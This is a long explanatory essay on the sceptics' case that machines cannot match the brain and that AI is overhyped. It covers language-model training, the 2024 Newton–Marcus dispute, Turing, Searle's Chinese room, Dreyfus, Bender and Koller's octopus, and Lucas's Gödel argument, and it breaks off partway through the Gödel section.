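# The sceptics' case that machines cannot match the brain and that AI is mostly hype

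## What the sceptics claim, and what "matching the brain" could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as holding a conversation or writing software. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the name for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, where researchers discussed whether the new digital computers could do something like thinking. The idea has had sceptics ever since. Some say a machine can never do what a living brain does, and others say companies sell AI as far more than it is, as promoters did with cryptocurrency. Both complaints now centre on the language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

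### Neural networks and language models

A language model is a neural network, and a neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small units called artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (a setting that fixes how much that input counts), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w, a constant b and a simple function σ:

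$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

A simple choice of σ gives 1 if the weighted sum reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both have a weight of 1. If the threshold is 2, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation "and". If the threshold is 1, it computes "or". Modern networks use smoother functions and arrange their neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

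Artificial neural networks are loosely modelled on nerve cells. A biological neuron receives signals from other cells across junctions called synapses. Some signals push it towards firing a pulse, others hold it back, and it fires when the combined push is strong enough. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described this process mathematically and showed that circuits of such simplified neurons could carry out any combination of certain logical operations, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth recounts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The weights in an artificial network represent the strengths of the synapses, but much of the cell has no counterpart in the formula. Seth suggests that digital computation may fail to capture features such as the fine timing of signals, electromagnetic fields and chemical messengers that diffuse freely between cells.

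A new network starts with random weights and produces nonsense. Training is the process of adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, two critics who deny that any machine will ever equal human intelligence, write down the goal in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Given n examples, each pairing an input x with a correct output y, training seeks the function f that makes this average as small as possible:

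$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss, ℓ, measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct output is the next token, usually a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. A computer works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text, without a programmer entering any rule about France.

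A network trained only this way continues text, which is different from answering a question. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reward. People or automatic checks score its outputs, and the network is adjusted to favour outputs that score well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, developers began using human feedback in 2022, alongside the first chatbots, and in 2024 began having models write out intermediate steps before answering. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage of training better than the later ones.

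### Three claims that can come apart

The impossibility claim is that no machine, or no machine trained on data, can ever match human cognition. The current-limits claim is that today's systems lack some ability, which leaves open whether later ones could have it. The hype claim is that those who profit from AI have greatly overstated its usefulness and prospects.

Suppose a firm sells a program that translates contracts as well as the best human translators, but tells investors that it will double its customers' profits, when translation makes up one per cent of their costs. The hype claim is true of this program, even though it has every ability its job requires. Now suppose the program loses track of defined terms in contracts longer than fifty pages, the firm admits this and prices it accordingly, and next year's version handles long contracts. Only the current-limits claim is true of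 this program. Finally, suppose that no machine will ever match the whole of a human mind, but this program translates contracts flawlessly and sells at a fair price. The claims are not completely separate here, because if no machine can ever match people, today's machines must also fall short somewhere, though it may be in abilities far removed from anything the customer wants.

Some sceptics do hold such combinations of views. Landgrebe and Smith call their impossibility claim "modal and universal", meaning it covers every machine that could exist. Yet in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) they granted that AI could be "of considerable utility" in narrow settings, and in 2026 they describe language models as "very effective and efficient" for software engineering, provided people review the output carefully. Karpf takes nearly the reverse position in *Weighing in on Casey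 Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, writing that "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured."

Evidence that AI has been oversold does not show that machines can never match the brain. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, a column from late 2020, describes a Google Health program for diagnosing breast cancer whose results outside scientists said they could not check, and forty AI start-ups, many of which an analyst found less valuable than advertised. It then ends by stating that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence". The columnist partly concedes that the evidence does not establish this by calling the prediction "my guess, and my hope". Landgrebe and Smith are more careful. They argue at length that developers' test scores are unreliable, but state outright that bad tests do not prove their impossibility claim.

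### Four things that "matching a brain" could mean

In the plainest sense, a machine matches the brain if it does the tasks that people do as well as they do them. Seth also defines intelligence by what a system can do, borrowing a definition from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but writers define it differently. Seth requires human level or better in at least all the ways that humans are intelligent. An autumn 2026 essay in the magazine Prospect gives the typical definition as doing any cognitive task at least as well as the average person, and objects that the industry quietly leaves out empathy and emotional intelligence. In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith made full mastery of human dialogue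 a necessary condition. A developer who calls AGI close and a critic who calls it impossible may therefore be using different definitions.

Evidence about performance comes from watching systems work and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if its questions or answers were in the training data, which is called contamination. It can also understate that ability. Critics emphasised that some language models could not count the letter r in "strawberry", but these models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so the error is weak evidence about their reasoning.

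A machine could also match a brain by working in the same way inside. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not match him in this sense, because it relied on calculation on a scale that no human player could attempt. *AI-as-exploration* (Coelho Mollo, 2025) reports that language models reach human-level accuracy when they combine new and invented concepts, but most probably do so in ways radically different from those that researchers propose for people. Salis and Lieto (2026) examine claims for CENTAUR, a language model that its makers proposed as a unified model of human cognition, and argue that human-level results do not, as a general rule, justify inferring human-like computation. The evidence would be better if a machine made the same mistakes as people and slowed down where they do, or if its internal activity lined up with brain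 recordings. The closest match would be a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. None of this is needed to show equal performance, so a critic who proves that the mechanisms differ has not shown that the machine will do worse.

Understanding is harder to test, because people disagree about what it is. If it is an ability, researchers can test for it. Someone who understands fractions can solve a problem unlike any in the textbook and can say what would change if one of the numbers changed, and researchers can test a machine the same way, with reworded or unfamiliar problems. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a failure of ability in mind when he says that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", in a talk reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun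 discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He says they cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world, and an experiment could prove him wrong. Other critics hold that a system might give every correct answer and still attach no meaning to the words. No test result can count for or against that view, so the two sides have to argue about what meaning is.

Consciousness is separate from intelligence. Seth takes his definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. A system could in principle behave intelligently without feeling anything, and an animal could feel a great deal without being clever. Behaviour is therefore weak evidence of consciousness, especially in a machine trained on what people have written about their feelings. Researchers can instead check whether a machine has the features that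 a scientific theory of consciousness requires, but the result is only as good as the theory. Seth points out that the best-known review of this kind assumes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever material carries them out. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* grants that a system might reproduce complex behaviour, and even a detailed model of itself, without experiencing anything. It adds that a physical difference between a simulation and a living body does not by itself show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

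### Who asserts what

Landgrebe and Smith make the widest impossibility claim. They hold that the brain is a complex system of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model, and that a computer can only run models. They call themselves strict materialists, so their claim does not appeal to a soul. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they extend it from intelligence to understanding, will and consciousness, so it covers every sense of matching the brain except, perhaps, good performance on narrow tasks.

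The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij of Radboud University also argues that creating human-like or human-level cognition is impossible, but on different grounds. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), she, Olivia Guest, Antonina Kolokolova, Patricia Rich and others argue that the task is intractable, meaning that the computing time needed would grow beyond any practical limit. Their proof concerns machines that learn from examples of human behaviour. They do not object to the idea that thinking is a form of computation, and they consider it useful to cognitive science. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof.

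Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but he doesn't rule it out. He thinks it becomes more plausible as machines grow more like brains or living things. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places him between the functionalists and those who tie consciousness to biology. He is often listed among people who say that machines cannot match the brain, but his doubt is about consciousness, so a machine could outperform people at every task without contradicting him.

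LeCun's claim is about one design, the language model. He calls language models essentially a dead end, and has called the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He thinks another approach could get there, and said in April 2026 that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. His own company has raised over $1 billion to develop that approach, so he too has a financial stake in the answer. Doubt about present systems extends beyond the industry's critics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that they were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

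Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, is close to LeCun on this. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that pure language models will not reach AGI unless developers add symbolic methods, which are programs that follow explicit rules. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he calls the models useful but unlikely ever to bring the promised revolution, though he thinks AGI could. He has also called AI "wildly overhyped", a phrase the technology journalist Casey Newton quotes in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*.

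The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the writer Ed Zitron focus mainly on AI hype. Bender and Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), are largely concerned with who has the power to define what AI is, and who gains when the public believes that definition. Zitron is concerned with the AI business, which he expects to fail. None of their arguments depends on a proof that there are things machines can never do.

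### The dispute of December 2024

Newton's essay, published in his newsletter Platformer on 5 December 2024, divided AI's critics into two camps. The first, which he associated with people who build or study the systems, believes that AI is "real and dangerous". The second, which he associated with outsiders who write newsletters and post on social networks, believes that AI "is fake and sucks". He put himself in the first camp.

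He also summarised the outsiders' argument as he understood it. They say language models cannot become superintelligent, or far more capable than any human, because they predict text and do not understand concepts as people do. They add that making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, and that these limits are permanent because the approach itself is flawed. They conclude that investors will probably never get their money back. Newton added a conclusion he thought sceptics rarely state, which is that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and language models will fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles of the cryptocurrency boom.

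That chain moves from the limits of one design to whether an industry will make a profit, and then to a forecast about all machines. The forecast needs the further premise that no other design will succeed. Marcus, whom Newton treated as the camp's main source, rejects that premise. He told Newton that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve", though probably through something other than more data and computing power. Newton's evidence against the camp was that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure the following year. These figures count against the claim that the product is useless, but they don't show that the spending will pay off, and they have no bearing on whether it is impossible for machines to match the brain.

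Benjamin Riley, a self-described sceptic who writes about AI in education, replied within a week in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). He described nine groups of sceptics, among them cognitive scientists, teachers, critics of AI art and scholars of technology and oppression. Marcus has a group to himself because he fits several of the others. For each of the other eight, Riley asked whether its members think that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for the one he called neo-Luddite, which includes Zitron. When Riley pressed Newton for examples other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and a blog called Pivot to AI. Marcus also objected, and reported in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton still thought his own framing was fair.

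Riley was right about who believes what, but he grouped people more by their professions and concerns than by their claims, so his groups can also mislead. For example, he listed van Rooij among cognitive scientists, many of whom think AGI is achievable, although van Rooij had just published a proof that nobody could build it by learning from examples.

Newton's stronger argument was that GPT-4 correctly answered all the published questions Marcus had used to show the failures of two earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. A critic's list of what models cannot do may therefore be out of date within a year. Marcus replied that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples, and that the models still "miss slight variations". Only new questions that developers have not seen can show whether the models have improved more generally or just learned his examples.

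## The argument that running a program is not understanding

New test questions could in principle settle the dispute between Marcus and Newton, but they could not settle whether a machine attaches any meaning to its words. Some philosophers argue that it doesn't, because a computer only follows a program, and someone can follow a program for using words without knowing what the words mean. In 1950, thirty years before the best-known version of this argument appeared, the mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid the problem by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about behaviour.

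### Turing's answers of 1950

In Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer without seeing either. Both try to persuade the judge that they are the human. If the judge cannot reliably tell which is which, the computer wins. Turing thought "machine" and "think" were too vague to argue about, but that people could agree on who had won the game.

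Turing then answered the objections he expected, many of which had the form "a machine will never do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He said people seldom supported these claims, and he thought they underestimated how versatile machines might become. A programmer could easily make a machine give wrong answers, for instance. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the 1840s, had objected that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that computers can surprise even their programmers, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He also proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it with rewards and punishments, and he expected that its teacher would know little about what went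 on inside it. This describes a trained network fairly well, and Lovelace's objection applies poorly to such a network because nobody writes down in advance what it will learn.

Another objection was that people cannot be machines because nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every situation. Turing answered that this confused rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, which govern them whether they know it or not. Nobody can write a complete rulebook for politeness, but a polite person's nervous system may still obey laws that a machine could copy.

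The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that nobody can inspect another person's feelings either, and that people credit each other with thoughts because of how they behave. He granted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering whether machines could think.

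### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that good answers do not prove understanding. His main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say, and Schank's programs could give answers of this kind too. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view strong AI, which he defined as the claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, his term for using computers as tools to study the mind.

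Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he looks up their shapes in an English rulebook to find which characters to pass back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. If they ask for his favourite colour, he might pass back the characters for "blue" without knowing that the question was about colours. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program either.

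Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. They tell a machine how to manipulate symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have meaningful contents. A thought about an election is about that election.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
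4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room is his evidence for premise 3. He often states that premise as a contrast between syntax (the rules for handling symbols) and semantics (their meaning).

Searle accepted that a machine can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He called it "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking system from other materials. Such a system would need the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as an electric motor must match a petrol engine's output to drive a car as fast. He denied only that a program could supply this power.

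The argument also sets no limit on what a machine can do, because Searle assumes that the room gives perfect answers. Even if he is right, a machine could translate novels and prove theorems better than any person. He would deny only that its program made it understand them. Anyone who cites the Chinese room to show that AI will never do some job has misread it.

Language models work by multiplying numbers by weights, so they do not look much like a rulebook. Searle had already argued that this makes no difference, because an ordinary computer can do any neural network's calculations one step at a time, and so could a man with a pencil, given enough time. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one part of the network without learning any Chinese. So if premise 3 is true, it applies to today's models as much as to Schank's programs.

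### Three replies

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, his notes and the stored characters. They reject premise 3, or at least Searle's evidence for it, because a part can lack an ability that the whole has, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

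The memorising answer works only if any understanding would have to be Searle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection to this, the virtual mind reply, developed by the philosopher David Cole and others. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The program's answers do not describe Searle. If the program also takes questions in Korean, the Korean answers might describe someone with different memories who denies knowing any Chinese. Any understanding may therefore belong to a mind that the running program creates, and Searle's own ignorance is not evidence about that mind. But this doesn't show that such a mind exists, since a video game character also has traits that the console lacks, and few players think the character has a mind.

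The robot reply starts from the fact that people usually learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating one. Its supporters would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. They accept premise 3 but think premise 1 leaves out this important connection, so the conclusion about programs by themselves would not apply to the robot. Searle noted that they had conceded that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but they are all still meaningless shapes to him.

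The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world. Other links might work, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones. The disagreement depends on where meaning comes from. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a word refers to something partly because of the speaker's connections with it, so a brain that had always lived in a vat, fed false experiences, could not even wonder whether it was in a vat. Searle continued to tie meaning to conscious experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A camera could therefore affect what a machine's words mean if Putnam is right, but on Searle's view it only gives the man in the room more symbols to process.

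The brain-simulator reply concerns a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If this program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. The reply directly contradicts premise 3, since it makes the right pattern of activity sufficient for understanding. Searle responded with a version in which water pipes replace the neurons and the man opens and closes valves according to instructions. The pipes reproduce the pattern, but he thinks it absurd that they, or the pipes and the man together, understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation lacks the brain's physical power to cause thoughts, just as a computer simulation of a stomach lacks the power to digest a pizza.

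That comparison works only if understanding is like digestion, which a simulated stomach cannot do, rather than like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator can. The two sides disagree about which it resembles. In 1980 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out an awkward consequence of Searle's position. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, the patient would go on talking as before. But if the chips lacked the brain's special power, at some point he would stop meaning anything by his words, and nobody listening could tell when.

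In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought premise 3 came so close to his conclusion that he was assuming what he had to prove. James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and they compared Searle to an imaginary critic who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for anyone to see them. In the same way, our failure to notice any understanding in the room might only reflect how little we know about understanding.

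Searle replied that light is a physical effect of physical causes, whereas symbols, as symbols, can only trigger the program's next step. They also have no fixed meaning. The man in the room could decide that the characters stood for chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock market forecasts. This supports premise 3 better than the man's ignorance does, but the argument is weaker when the symbols control a robot, because reading them as chess moves would not explain why its arm keeps reaching for the hamburger. The Churchlands are right that the room makes premise 3 plausible but doesn't prove it.

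### Dreyfus on skill and what matters

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had started criticising AI much earlier, and he did make claims about what programs could do. In a 1965 report he compared the field to alchemy, and he expanded his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs then consisted largely of hand-written symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that most human skill does not consist of rules. He later distinguished "knowing-that", the deliberate reasoning people use on an unfamiliar problem, from "knowing-how", which they use to recognise a face or find the right thing to say without considering alternatives.

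He also argued that people see at once what matters in a situation because of their bodies, their goals and the culture they grew up in. He didn't think anyone could write this ability down as a list of facts. For example, a program with rules about restaurants might conclude that a customer who ran out without paying thought the food was bad. If the customer left because the fire alarm went off, the programmer can add a rule about alarms. But the alarm might have been a drill, or part of a film on the television above the bar. Each new rule needs further rules about when to apply it, whereas a waiter can see what is happening.

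Churchland and Churchland recount that the more knowledge programmers gave their programs, the harder it became for the programs to find the relevant part in time. By the early 1980s, programs that recognised objects took far longer than a real visual system, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain.

Dreyfus's argument against rules applied to systems whose makers had to state what they knew. Training removes that requirement, because a network learns to recognise a face from examples. The resulting skill is closer to knowing-how than to knowing-that, and the network's makers usually can't state it as rules either. The network does still follow rules, since every step is arithmetic, but they are more like Turing's laws of behaviour than his rules of conduct. People's inability to write down a skill is therefore no longer a reason to think that a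 machine cannot have it.

Dreyfus's point about bodies and goals still applies to trained networks. A network trained on text can pick up what its writers thought was important, but it never gets hungry or tired, and it has nothing to lose. Dreyfus did not rule out that some artificial system might think, so he leaves room for a machine that has what these networks lack. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a body acting in an environment, have tried to work out what such a machine would need. In developmental robotics, for example, researchers show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Ziemke argued in 2016 that a robot with layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that symbols must be connected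 to the world through senses and movement, but thinks even a robot with this connection would lack the feeling of understanding.

Unlike Searle's argument, this one implies a limit on what machines can do. If a sense of what matters requires a body with needs, a machine without one should misjudge unfamiliar situations. Language models now handle much of the everyday context in conversation, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Physical work is a harder test. LeCun's complaint that language models cannot predict the physical effects of their actions resembles Dreyfus's objection.

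### Bender and Koller's octopus

Searle let his room pass every test. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text would eventually fail one. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what someone uses it to communicate. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

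$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents behind them. For example, the words "Open the window!" might be paired with a speaker's wish for fresh air, and to understand the words is to work out that wish. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it has no way of learning which intent belongs with which expression.

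In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then the first islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, but it recalls what usually followed similar messages and replies, "Cool idea, great job!" She accepts this because she assumes that whoever sends English sentences means something by them. Finally, a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar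 plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Because Bender and Koller predicted failure, evidence can count against them. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper for teachers, points out that they had also predicted that a model could not learn arithmetic from text alone. In 2023, Nayoung Lee and colleagues taught small networks to add whole numbers. But arithmetic is a favourable case for learning from text, because much of the meaning of "7" lies in its relations to other numbers, which the text displays, while "coconut" refers to something the octopus has never seen.

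Still, text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. Suppose the islander mentions that her camp is three minutes' walk from the spring, the spring is four minutes from the beach, and the camp is five minutes from the beach. If the paths are straight and she walks at a steady pace, the three places form a triangle with a right angle at the spring. With enough remarks like these, the octopus could map an island it had never visited. It would not know which way was north or what a spring looked like, and Bender and Koller could fairly say that it had learned the island's layout without learning what the words referred to. But the layout is part of what the messages are about, and knowing it would help the octopus give sensible directions.

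The octopus would first have to work out which words were numbers and which were places, and countless theories would fit the messages. Guerzhoy suggests that it could use Occam's razor, preferring the simplest theory when all else is equal. He compares it to the early astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets without knowing what caused them. Johannes Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had collected. The octopus could also notice which words came up at high tide, then work from the tides towards physics. Guerzhoy treats this as a kind of cheating, since the tide is not part of the text, and asks his students whether physical and mathematical constants could help in the same way. The number π is more promising than the gravitational constant G, whose digits depend on the units.

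Guerzhoy concludes only that learning about the world this way is not impossible in principle, or at least that nobody has given a clear reason why it would be. That is reasonable, but the simplest theory can be wrong, and the octopus cannot test its theory before it cuts the cable.

Many current models learn from more than text, which was all the octopus had. Developers train them on pictures with captions and reward them when the code they write runs correctly. Human ratings of their answers also give them evidence about what users meant as well as what they wrote. Bender and Koller did not rule out progress of this kind. They wrote that large language models might become important components of a full solution, and their argument covers only systems that learn from text alone. One of their other examples is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing what any of the programs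 do. A model that runs its own programs during training and sees the results has some of the information that the Java model lacked.

### A system that sees, acts and corrects itself

Suppose a grower gives a model a camera and control of a greenhouse's water valves, and tells it to keep the tomatoes alive. Its developers trained it on text, images and the results of its actions. The camera picks up drooping leaves, so the model opens a valve. Ten minutes later the soil still looks pale and dry. The model infers that the pipe is probably blocked and opens a second line, and the soil darkens.

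Bender and Koller's argument does not cover this system, which has learned the word "dry" together with pictures of dry soil and with what happens after a valve opens. They said the octopus could not pick out the object a word refers to from a set of physical objects, and this system can find the tomatoes. It might still misread what the grower wants, but ordinary testing would reveal that.

Dreyfus's argument applies only in part. His objection to rules doesn't apply, because nobody wrote a rule about blocked pipes. His point about needs does, because the grower chose the goal and the model loses nothing if the plants die. Suppose the water from the second line is running towards an electrical socket at the edge of the picture. A gardener would notice, even though nobody had mentioned sockets. If the model also reliably notices such things, it doesn't need a body with needs to do this job.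 If it keeps missing them, Dreyfus may be right that it needs one.

Searle's argument applies here just as it did to Schank's programs. A man could take the computer's place, receive numbers from the camera, do the arithmetic and send numbers to the valves without learning there were any tomatoes. Searle granted that people would find it "irresistible" to credit a robot with understanding if it behaved just like a person, but thought they should stop once they learned that a program explained its behaviour. Someone who accepts premise 3 will therefore say that running its program does not give the greenhouse model any understanding of water, even if it never loses a plant. Someone who shares Putnam's view of meaning may say that it understands a little. The two could still agree completely about how well it will look after the tomatoes.

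## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still expect machines to do everything that people do. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine could, basing his case on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The argument still appears in sceptical writing about AI, such as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020).

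### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a computer could check every step of a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

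Take any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and call it F. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove. Gödel also showed how to construct one. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turned "F proves this formula" into a claim about whether a number with certain properties exists. He then built a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it:

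$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{Provable}_F(G)$$

Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and F has enough arithmetic to carry it out, so F would also prove that G is provable. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which makes G true.

A different system can still prove G, if only by including it as an axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out. In 1944, for example, Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this, but mathematicians still accept Goodstein's proof, which uses stronger methods.

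### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, treated a machine as a formal system in physical form. It has a limited number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation, so someone with enough time and paper could write out whatever it does as a series of proofs. His argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is that of a machine, and therefore of some formal system F.
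2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, G.
3. I can see that G is true.
4. Therefore I can do something that F cannot, so I am not F.

The obvious answer is to add G to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Giving the machine a procedure for adding Gödel sentences automatically doesn't help, because the enlarged system has another one that the procedure misses. Turing had already dismissed such victories as petty, since each is over only one machine and people also get plenty of questions wrong. Lucas agreed that the question was "niggling", but one difference was enough for his purpose, which was to show that minds and machines are different.

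He thought engineers might one day build machines that outdid people in nearly every respect. So even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect machines to fail at translation, medicine or most of mathematics. He also allowed that a very complicated device might answer the Gödel question correctly. In that case, he said, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine. A neural network on an ordinary computer would still count as a machine, however complicated, because every step it takes follows a definite rule.

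### How would anyone know that F is consistent?

Most logicians reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that much itself:

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Con(F) is the arithmetical statement that F is consistent. If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G, which no consistent F can do. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So far the person has not proved anything that the machine cannot. To do so, the person has to know that F is consistent, and as Putnam objected in 1960, there is little reason to think that people can always tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard objection and reports a "wide consensus" that arguments like Lucas's fail.

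Even experts can be wrong about consistency. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent.

Lucas admitted that there was "no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency, but he thought informal arguments could make it reasonable to believe in, and that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all. But assuming consistency is not the same as knowing it, and a machine can make the same assumption. If its programmers add Con(F) to its axioms, it will prove G as easily as Lucas does. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) makes the related point that mathematicians are fallible when they choose their starting assumptions, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from choosing them in the same fallible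 way.

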